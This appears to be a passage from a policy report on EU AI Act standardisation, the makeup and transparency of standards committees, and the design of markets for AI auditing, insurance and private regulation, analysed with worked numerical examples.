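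CEN-CENELEC also writes that "This standard changes everything", which is hard to accept. EN 18286 can require the Lyon company to have a procedure for testing its CV tool, but the detailed methods for Articles 9 to 15 have to come from the other standards. In October 2026, according to the Parliament's briefing, all of these were still in development. They concern:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
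- logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, views EN 18286 more favourably. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that the standard turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify, and that consumers will get stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC is not neutral, because its experts helped write the standard, but its support is some evidence that industry did not write the standard entirely for its own convenience.

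It is also not entirely clear in law whether the quality management standard, EN 18286, can provide a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that includes Article 17, so EU legislators evidently think a standard can provide one there. A company that relied on EN 18286 in a dispute would probably be safe, but an opponent could argue that the presumption does not cover Article 17.

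Applying EN 18286 also does not qualify a provider to self-assess a biometric system, because that requires applying standards on the system requirements. For now, EN 18286 is useful because companies can start building their quality systems more than a year before the duties begin.

### Why general-purpose models have a code instead

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document these models and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

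Article 40 allows harmonised standards for the duties of general-purpose AI providers, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Companies instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

The Act relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, rather than a formal standard, largely because of timing. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models; Parliament and the Council added it later. The chapter's duties were due to start a year after the Act came into force, and no formal European standard on a new subject could have been ready by then. The experts finished the code in under a year. The subject also suited a consensus committee poorly, since a handful of companies build the most capable models and nobody had settled how to test them for dangerous capabilities.

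Providers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to evaluate their models. Part of the chapter resembles a management system standard. Under Commitment 8, a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, which it identifies as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. More than a year after the code appeared, it was therefore still uncertain what a signatory had to do to meet this commitment.

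Beyond management, the code expects providers of models with systemic risk to have independent outside experts evaluate those models, with some exceptions. The voluntary code therefore creates more demand for outside checking of frontier AI than the compulsory rules do for most high-risk systems.

The code's legal effect is weaker than that of a standard. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, and one that refuses to sign must show that it does so by other adequate means. But signatories get no presumption of conformity, so if the Commission thinks that a signatory has broken the law, it can weigh all the evidence without having to overcome a presumption in the company's favour. The EU confirmed in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that codes have "limited legal effect". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding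 legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

In practice the difference may be small. The Commission has endorsed the code and also enforces the Act, so fining a company that follows the code would be awkward. The more serious weakness is that companies can refuse to sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still obey the Act, but the Commission has to examine whatever alternative to the code they offer.

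The Act treats codes as a temporary measure until harmonised standards arrive, which could take years. For high-risk AI, 41 months passed between the Commission's request for standards and the first citation of one. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first would take effect in mid-2030. Frontier models will have changed so much by then that a code that experts can rewrite in months may work better, even though it gives companies less certainty.

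### Was the postponement justified?

The legislators defend the delay by arguing that applying the rules on schedule would have made compliance much more expensive without good reason. A large company could have hired lawyers and engineers to interpret Articles 9 to 15. A firm of thirty people would have had to buy that advice, and might have had to start again when the standards came out. National authorities, some of which did not yet exist, could have interpreted the same words differently.

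Defenders can also point out that the standards are hard to write. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model can give different answers to the same question, that providers often don't control all their data, and that a system may score well on benchmarks by picking up superficial patterns. A test for a standard has to be precise enough for separate laboratories to get similar results, yet models and methods of attack change quickly. A committee that ignored these problems could have met the deadline with a bad document, and the presumption of conformity would have protected companies that followed it.

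Critics disagree about what went wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment doesn't fix this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time. Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), instead attacked the wider Digital Omnibus for taking protection away from people. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards are drafted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

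Raposo is right that a later date does not make a requirement easier to meet. But many complaints about the Act's burden were about uncertainty, which good standards would reduce. It is hard to judge whether the requirements are excessive until companies know what meeting them involves.

The rights groups have the stronger point, because the legislators postponed all of the chapter's first three sections, including duties that need no technical standard. One requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Another requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The EU could have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depended on JTC 21's standards. Discrimination and data protection law still applies in the meantime, but someone rejected by a CV-screening tool in 2027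 will have fewer ways to find out why.

The fixed dates limit how long the standards bodies can delay the law. If the remaining standards are not ready, the duties for Annex III systems will still begin on 2 December 2027, and providers will have to meet them without a presumption of conformity. Companies need time to apply a standard after it is published, so the drafts have to be finished by about the middle of 2027. If they aren't, the Commission will have to write common specifications in a hurry or ask legislators for another postponement, which they would find hard to refuse after granting one for the same reason.

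## Who writes AI standards, and can they keep up?

Companies and consultancies supply a large share, perhaps a majority, of the people who write Europe's AI standards, and civil society supplies about a tenth. Critics say a committee with this makeup should not decide how much bias or risk the public has to accept. They also say committees work too slowly to keep up with AI. It is hard to address both complaints, because the easiest way to write a standard faster is to let fewer people take part.

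### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the best public attempt to count them in *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others from posts and conference pages, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American corporations, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

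The European Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, so the count missed at least 57. If none of those missing worked in industry, companies and consultancies would make up 39% of a committee of 200.

In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry experts were in the majority. But a year later it replied to the European Ombudsman by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a closed platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or who counts as independent. A self-employed consultant could count as independent in the questionnaire and as a consultant in the LinkedIn count.

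The same ambiguity affects BSI's committee. Corporate Europe Observatory classed over half of the committee's 89 listed members as industry. In Jones and Tan's 2023 figures, companies and consultancies made up only 40%, but individual experts made up another 16%. Civil society has few seats however members are classified, with two of BSI's 89 members and 4% of the French committee.

Having a seat on a standards committee also matters less than having the time to use it. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

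### Why companies have the advantage

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and they need years of practice to use the procedures well. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked experts about civil society's role in JTC 21, and most described prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the complexity of the process and industry's dominance.

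Large companies can also take part in several countries at once. A firm with offices in Germany, France and Ireland can pay the membership fee in each and send someone to all three national committees. One experienced participant, speaking anonymously, recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point, and all turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described similar cases, with Microsoft employees regularly heading at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, but can still influence what the committee agrees.

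The EU tries to correct the imbalance by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, though none of them can vote on draft standards. According to the Commission's figures, they receive a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards in all fields, including AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000.

They do have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Groups without guaranteed seats also take part, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children.

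The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. These are good reasons to have many engineers on the committee, but they don't explain why the public can't find out who employs those engineers.

### Technical questions that are also political

Who sits on a standards committee matters more for AI than for screw threads. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and people who profit from the system may accept more risk than people subject to it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews (2025) that the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

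The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made this criticism in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the Act. They argued that the real rule-making would happen in CEN and CENELEC, because the draft's requirements were too general to apply without standards. These bodies had no experience with fundamental rights, and the European Parliament had no veto over what they wrote. Most providers would then assess themselves against the standards. *Standardised bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, applies the argument to Article 10, which requires "appropriate" data practices but largely leaves standards bodies to define that term.

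A dispute over the word "risk" shows why definitions in standards matter. ISO defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, and it can include missed opportunities. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, a company using this definition could have weighed people's rights against its profits. Nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until the Europeans had to apply it to a law. The Commission agreed that "risk" in the AI Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is partly why it ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

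The committee has declined to decide other questions. The Act allowed providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias where this was "strictly necessary", but the committee's draft on data didn't cover this rule. Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the rule was a permission, not a requirement, and that the committee had no earlier standard to build on and lacked the specific knowledge. Davenport adds that help would be welcome.

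A committee that can't agree on a limit may require only a procedure, which leaves each company to make the value choices that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared a private committee would make. The Lyon company with the CV-screening tool, for example, would decide for itself how large a gap between men and women to accept. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that focusing on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce.

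### What the EU's highest court has decided

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it difficult to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. In the first, *James Elliott* (2016), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on the crushed stone under its floors and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret that standard. The court held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The court relied partly on the Commission's control of the process, which included "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

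If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The ruling creates a problem for standards bodies because most of them sell their standards.

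The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a standard once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, but argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, anyone can now request EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not the record of how the committee developed it. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of the minutes or the list of participants.

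### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

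The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, she noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also quoted the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the bodies produced or how they produced it, and she found this claim hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, and it accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result.

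The Commission rejected the expert-group rules, however. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission said this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair reason not to copy all the rules, but the Commission could ask for experts' employers to be made public without barring anyone. It told the Ombudsman that it did not have this information, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

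The secrecy is slightly less strict than critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The full rule allows disclosure with consent and exempts information in the official minutes, though the public can't see those minutes.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to include more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

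The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission, but it does not establish that the CEN and CENELEC committees are balanced, because her remit does not extend to those bodies. Her suggestions are not binding.

### How much the safeguards can catch

The public enquiry and the national vote, which defenders of the system cite along with the consensus rule, are limited safeguards. Comments at the enquiry stage come after the committee has settled the document's structure, and industry holds a majority on many of the national committees behind the votes.

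The Commission's final check is a stronger safeguard. It has relied on outside consultants to check the standards for most products, but its own staff are checking the AI standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, despite what one participant called a big push from American technology companies.

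The Commission's checklist includes whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Applied strictly, this test would seem to rule out a standard that lets each provider pick its own limit on bias. But the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and rejecting a standard in 2027 would leave companies without one when their duties begin that December. The Commission will therefore be under pressure to accept a mediocre standard. After the Commission cites a standard, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object, but the Commission decides the outcome.

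The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes some experts' proposal for a "twin track". The existing bodies would keep writing the standards they handle well, such as those that make products work together, while the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital legislation. This would put an accountable public body in charge of the value choices. It might not be quicker, since the Commission missed its own deadline for explaining which AI systems are high-risk.

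### Rivalry on the international committee

European standards often start as international ones. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Whoever edits a document at SC 42, the international AI committee, therefore has early influence over European standards. Company employees edited six of the seven international standards with a named editor. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then the corresponding item at JTC 21.

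The argument over whether to use that standard in Europe delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted the delay to keep the work at the international level, but these interviewees offered no direct proof. The EU reportedly left the telecommunications body ETSI out of its request for AI standards because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

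This is better evidence of rivalry between companies and regulators than between governments. SC 42 has an American secretariat, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the committee's chair is a vice president of the research arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. That arrangement would be odd if the committee were divided into national camps. At JTC 21, all four representatives of Chinese companies in the LinkedIn count worked for Huawei.

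### Three years for a standard

ISO usually estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the standard was published 13 months after that release. In the 27 months after the European Commission requested its AI standards, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. The first of the requested standards to be cited took effect 14 months after GPT-5 was released.

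The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a new model does not make every clause obsolete. A requirement to keep tamper-proof logs is as useful for an AI agent as it was for a chatbot, though the logs must now also record how the agent used its tools. Test methods become outdated much faster. A set of attacks that worked on most models two years ago may be useless against current ones, and it won't include attacks that nobody had thought of at the time. Bisconti and Galisai add that small changes in the data can sharply reduce a system's performance, so an old pass may be weak evidence about a system that now has different users.

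### Ways to keep up

To work faster, a standards body can publish a less formal document first, such as BSI's PAS, or shorten its procedure, as JTC 21 did for its delayed drafts. Either way, fewer people have a say. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was both quick and open to many. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. But the model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. A fast document is probably best as a trial version with an expiry date, which a full committee then has to confirm or replace.

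Standards can also specify a process and leave out particular techniques, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. This has helped keep it usable since 2023, but it isn't enough for the EU's requirements for AI systems. The Commission's checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on the competence or resources of its maker.

Bisconti and Galisai propose separating general standards from narrower ones for particular uses, which could also help standards keep up because each part could change at its own speed. The tests would come from libraries updated periodically as new kinds of failure and attack appear.

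The case of the energy supplier whose AI agent missed the signs of carbon monoxide shows how such a living test suite could work. After the accident, whoever maintains the suite would add a few hundred conversations in which customers mention symptoms of poisoning without calling them an emergency. Every supplier with a similar agent would have to run these tests at the next refresh. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, only the supplier that had the accident would have to correct the fault.

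Because a model's answers vary, Bisconti and Galisai propose measuring how stable a result is over repeated runs and controlled changes, and reporting it with a confidence interval. Repeating every test after every update would cost too much, so the standard would have to specify what a company monitors continuously, what it tests at intervals and which changes trigger a full reassessment. Where nobody knows a safe threshold yet, they suggest releasing the system to a few users at first and watching for harm.

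Adding tests later also raises a legal difficulty, because the presumption of conformity depends on the edition that the Commission has cited and would not cover them. To address this, the Commission could cite the general standard once and approve each update to the tests separately, in weeks instead of months. It would need enough testing experts of its own to judge the changes. Developers should not see all of the new tests in advance, because they could train their models to pass them.

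## How would a market for AI safety assurance work, and why might it fail?

Even when a standard is good and current, someone competent has to check whether companies meet it, and in most proposals private firms would do this for a fee. Such a market works if buyers learn something true from a certificate that they couldn't have found out themselves. The main danger is that companies usually choose and pay their own examiners, so examiners may compete by being lenient.

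### Why careful developers need a certificate

Suppose the energy supplier whose AI agent missed the signs of carbon monoxide is looking for a replacement. One developer has spent £2 million testing its agent on emergencies, while another has spent nothing on this but has an equally reassuring brochure. The supplier can't tell which agent is safer, so it won't pay extra for the first, and the careful developer can't earn its £2 million back. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used car market in 1970. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good cars get too little for them and leave the market. AI developers are more likely to stay in the market but cut their testing.

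Publishing more information would help only a little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

A certificate helps a careful developer only if a careless one would fail the audit or have to spend heavily to pass it. If both can pass by filling in forms, the certificate doesn't show which one is careful, and the careful developer has paid for the paperwork as well as the testing.

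### Where demand could come from

The law can create demand immediately by requiring audits, as Illinois has done for large frontier developers. But a company that buys an audit only because it has to will want the cheapest and easiest one that the law accepts.

Customers have a better motive because they suffer if the system fails. Large customers can insist on an audit before they sign a contract, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to do the same, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. But customers care mostly about their own losses. A bank would pay to know whether an AI agent leaks account data, but would pay much less to know whether the same model helps strangers write malware.

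Investors also want to know about dangers that could bankrupt a company. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, they have no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

Insurers look like the most promising source of demand, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay for the mistake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this actually reduces harm. Insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else pays for part of the damage, an effect called moral hazard. To counter it, insurers can:

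- leave the client to pay part of each loss;
- charge careless clients more;
- inspect clients, or require them to follow a standard;
- refuse claims from clients who broke the terms.

Insurance makes an industry safer only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard, and sometimes they don't. Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

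Trout expects insurance to do little to reduce small, frequent faults in AI products, because developers already lose customers and face lawsuits over them. It could do more to prevent rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Developers might otherwise neglect these because they are racing for market share, competitors get much of the benefit of their safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident. A premium would make developers pay now for the risk of a disaster that might be years away.

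Insurers are least willing to cover catastrophes. According to Trout, existing policies probably covered most of the AI losses seen by late 2025, but almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

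Insurers are also retreating from more ordinary AI risks. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for an audit of it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the US government should help build an AI insurance market and that insurance would speed up AI adoption.

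Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to insist on proper inspections. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

This is a sensible way to provide the missing cover, but the owners might also agree to be lenient with one another, with no rival insurer to undercut or expose them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from such a law, though the company did not fund the research.

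### What a pass is worth

Much depends on the quality of the auditor. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that any auditor wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. One auditor catches 60% of the unsafe systems and another catches 20%.

| | Catches 60% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 40 | 80 |
| Unsafe share of all passes | 4.5% | 8.6% |
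| Safe share of all fails | 43% | 69% |

If a share *u* of systems is unsafe, and the auditor catches a share *d* of those and wrongly fails a share *f* of the safe ones, then the share of passing systems that are unsafe is *u*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*u*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *f*)].

Before any audit, 10% of the systems were unsafe, so a buyer learns very little from the weaker auditor's pass. That auditor also hurts developers of safe systems, which make up more than two-thirds of the systems it fails. Even the better auditor passes one unsafe system for every 21 safe ones. That error rate may be good enough for software that sorts invoices, but not for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

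If an unsafe system would cost its buyer £1 million, the buyer's expected loss is £100,000 without an audit, about £45,000 with a pass from the better auditor and about £86,000 with a pass from the weaker one. The better auditor's pass is therefore worth about £55,000 to the buyer, and the weaker auditor's about £14,000.

But the two certificates may look identical. A buyer who can't tell them apart will value both the same, somewhere between what each is worth, so a developer gains nothing by hiring the stricter auditor. The market was meant to help buyers who can't judge AI systems themselves, but it only works if those buyers can tell which auditors are strict.

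### Why leniency can pay

In another invented case, an auditor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it will lose a client worth £300,000. If it passes the system anyway, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out. Leniency pays unless exposure would cost the auditor more than £6 million, which is £300,000 divided by 0.05.

An auditing firm worth £2 million can't lose £6 million, so threatening it with a larger fine makes no difference. Deterring this firm would require raising the chance of exposure above 15%. For small auditors, frequent checks are therefore likely to work better than heavy penalties.

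Few auditors would do this calculation deliberately, but they can favour a client without lying, by choosing an easier test or accepting the developer's explanation of a worrying result. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors of frontier models also need the developer's cooperation to get access to its next model, which puts even those who charge nothing under pressure to avoid damaging findings.

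Defenders of private auditing reply that auditors have reason to be strict because their reputation is their main asset. This argument is strong where buyers can see an auditor's mistakes. But serious AI accidents are rare and audit reports are often confidential, so a lenient auditor could keep a good reputation for years. If its leniency did become known, some developers would hire it for that reason.

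### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, try to keep the competition between private checkers while preventing them from competing on leniency. They first published the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their view, governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI fast enough, while industry standards bodies have no democratic authority to decide questions such as how much bias is acceptable. They would divide the work like this:

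1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which have to show that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
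5. The government measures the results. If a regulator's clients have too many accidents, the government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the threat of losing their licences is supposed to keep them strict. They would also have a reason to invent better tools, such as software that looks for dangerous patterns in driving data. Hadfield and Clark add that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheat. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, each with its own required outcomes.

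The scheme suits self-driving cars because a government can count crashes. Hadfield and Clark also apply it to a much harder case, testing whether frontier models could help terrorists make biological weapons. They would have a government expert group license testing companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that attackers can't get such help from a model. If no attack happens, the testing may have been good, or nobody may have tried. The experts would therefore have to judge the testers' methods, which requires much of the technical skill that the government is presumed to lack.

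Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own experts and a proper budget for oversight. As warnings, they cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX, two cases in which governments relied on private checks and supervised them badly.

They also concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, which is close to the situation in frontier AI. If those companies provide enough business for only two private regulators, the government may hesitate to revoke either regulator's licence, because that would leave the other with a monopoly. Clark works for Anthropic, which a private regulator of frontier AI would oversee.

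### Independent verification organisations

American politicians have mostly taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Fathom, an American group that promotes IVOs, proposes that a government set safety goals and authorise independent expert bodies to work out how to measure whether a company has met those goals. Companies could choose whether to apply for certification. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law mentioned IVOs by name, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

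An IVO usually has less power than one of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an IVO produce evidence and leave the decisions to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. Each finding would apply to one version of a system in one setting, so someone would have to review it if the developer updated the model or a customer used the system for something else.

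Since Fathom's scheme is voluntary, developers need a reason to join. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from lawsuits, a protection they would lose if they broke the private body's rules. This might attract developers, but it could leave victims unable to sue, as the first draft of California's SB 813 could have done. Customers' preference for certified products would be a safer incentive if it were strong enough.

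### How should a government reward vigilance?

Whoever licenses private regulators also has to give them a reason to look hard for faults. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch can backfire.

The model has 50 AI companies, which race to bring new technology to market, and 50 private regulators. A company that skips safety work moves faster but may cause a disaster. A regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how careful to be, and a company that gets caught has to slow down. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most. The important cases are those where each company gains by taking risks, but society would be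 better off if companies were careful.

The government can pay the regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, a regulator gets 1.2 units only if it catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it gets 1.2 units by default but has to give them back if it misses an unsafe company.

The bounty fails because many companies learn to behave well only when they face a good regulator. That regulator then catches nobody, gets no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent, while a lax regulator breaks even. In the long run, regulators stop investing and companies go back to taking risks. Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator facing the same companies keeps its payment and earns 0.2. A lax one misses the unsafe companies, returns the payment and earns nothing. Many regulators, though not all, then invest, and more companies become careful.

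Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe ones. The government deters more dangerous behaviour, but it also slows companies down when society would gain from letting them take the risk. They conclude that the market strikes a better balance when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. This result depends partly on their assumption that a government regulator always investigates with the same effort and can't learn to reduce it. They also find that unnecessary slowdowns matter much less once the model includes large harms to outsiders, which are a central worry about frontier AI.

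The model assigns companies to regulators, so it doesn't account for companies seeking out a lenient one, which is its biggest omission. It also leaves out collusion between companies and regulators. Bova and colleagues say it isn't clear what detection rate to expect in practice.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovered only half of the misses, a lax regulator would keep its payment half the time and earn 0.6 on average, three times as much as a good one. The government would then have to raise the payment above 2 units to make good tools worth buying. In general, the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed the cost of doing the job well. As they acknowledge, the government therefore still has to investigate AI companies itself, even with private regulators.

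### The failures and their proposed cures

Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues both propose safeguards against the ways in which an assurance market could go wrong. The main ones, with the problems they leave, are:

| Failure | Proposed cure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose lenient auditors | An outside body assigns auditors, by rotation or competition | Few firms may be qualified for a given test |
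| The audit covers too little | Set the scope in advance and publish what the auditor did not examine | Buyers may read only the word "pass" |
| Auditors grow too close to developers | No shares in clients, no consultancy for them, and a gap before changing sides | Most experts already know one another |
| Auditors do poor work | An overseer rechecks audits and can withdraw an auditor's status | The overseer needs money and experts of its own |
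| Harm falls on outsiders | Lawmakers decide which risks to check, and victims can sue | Auditors may be too small to pay |

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan for the first problem. Companies would have to pay fees into a common fund that neither they nor the auditors would help run. Qualified auditors would submit plans for each job, and a committee would choose among them, considering competence before price. A company could object to its auditor over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. The fund would pay auditors for completed stages of work whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more faults, which fits Bova and colleagues' warning about bounties. Auditors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding information.

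In the £300,000 example, an auditor would no longer keep a client by being lenient, but it would also have no client to impress with good work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to recheck some audits, including some chosen at random, and want the results to affect who gets future jobs. If the body rechecked one audit in five and always spotted leniency, a £1.5 million penalty would be enough to deter it.

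The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of their plan better than the whole. American companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose their own auditors. Drug review is a closer precedent, since drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews and can't choose another reviewer, but the FDA is a government agency. A fund that assigns private auditors to AI companies would be largely new. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation, the field that the fund would pay for.

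The fund would also move the risk of capture to its administrator. A government that wanted to please AI companies could appoint someone friendly to them, who would assign undemanding auditors to every developer. In a market with many separate clients and auditors, at least some audits would probably be strict.

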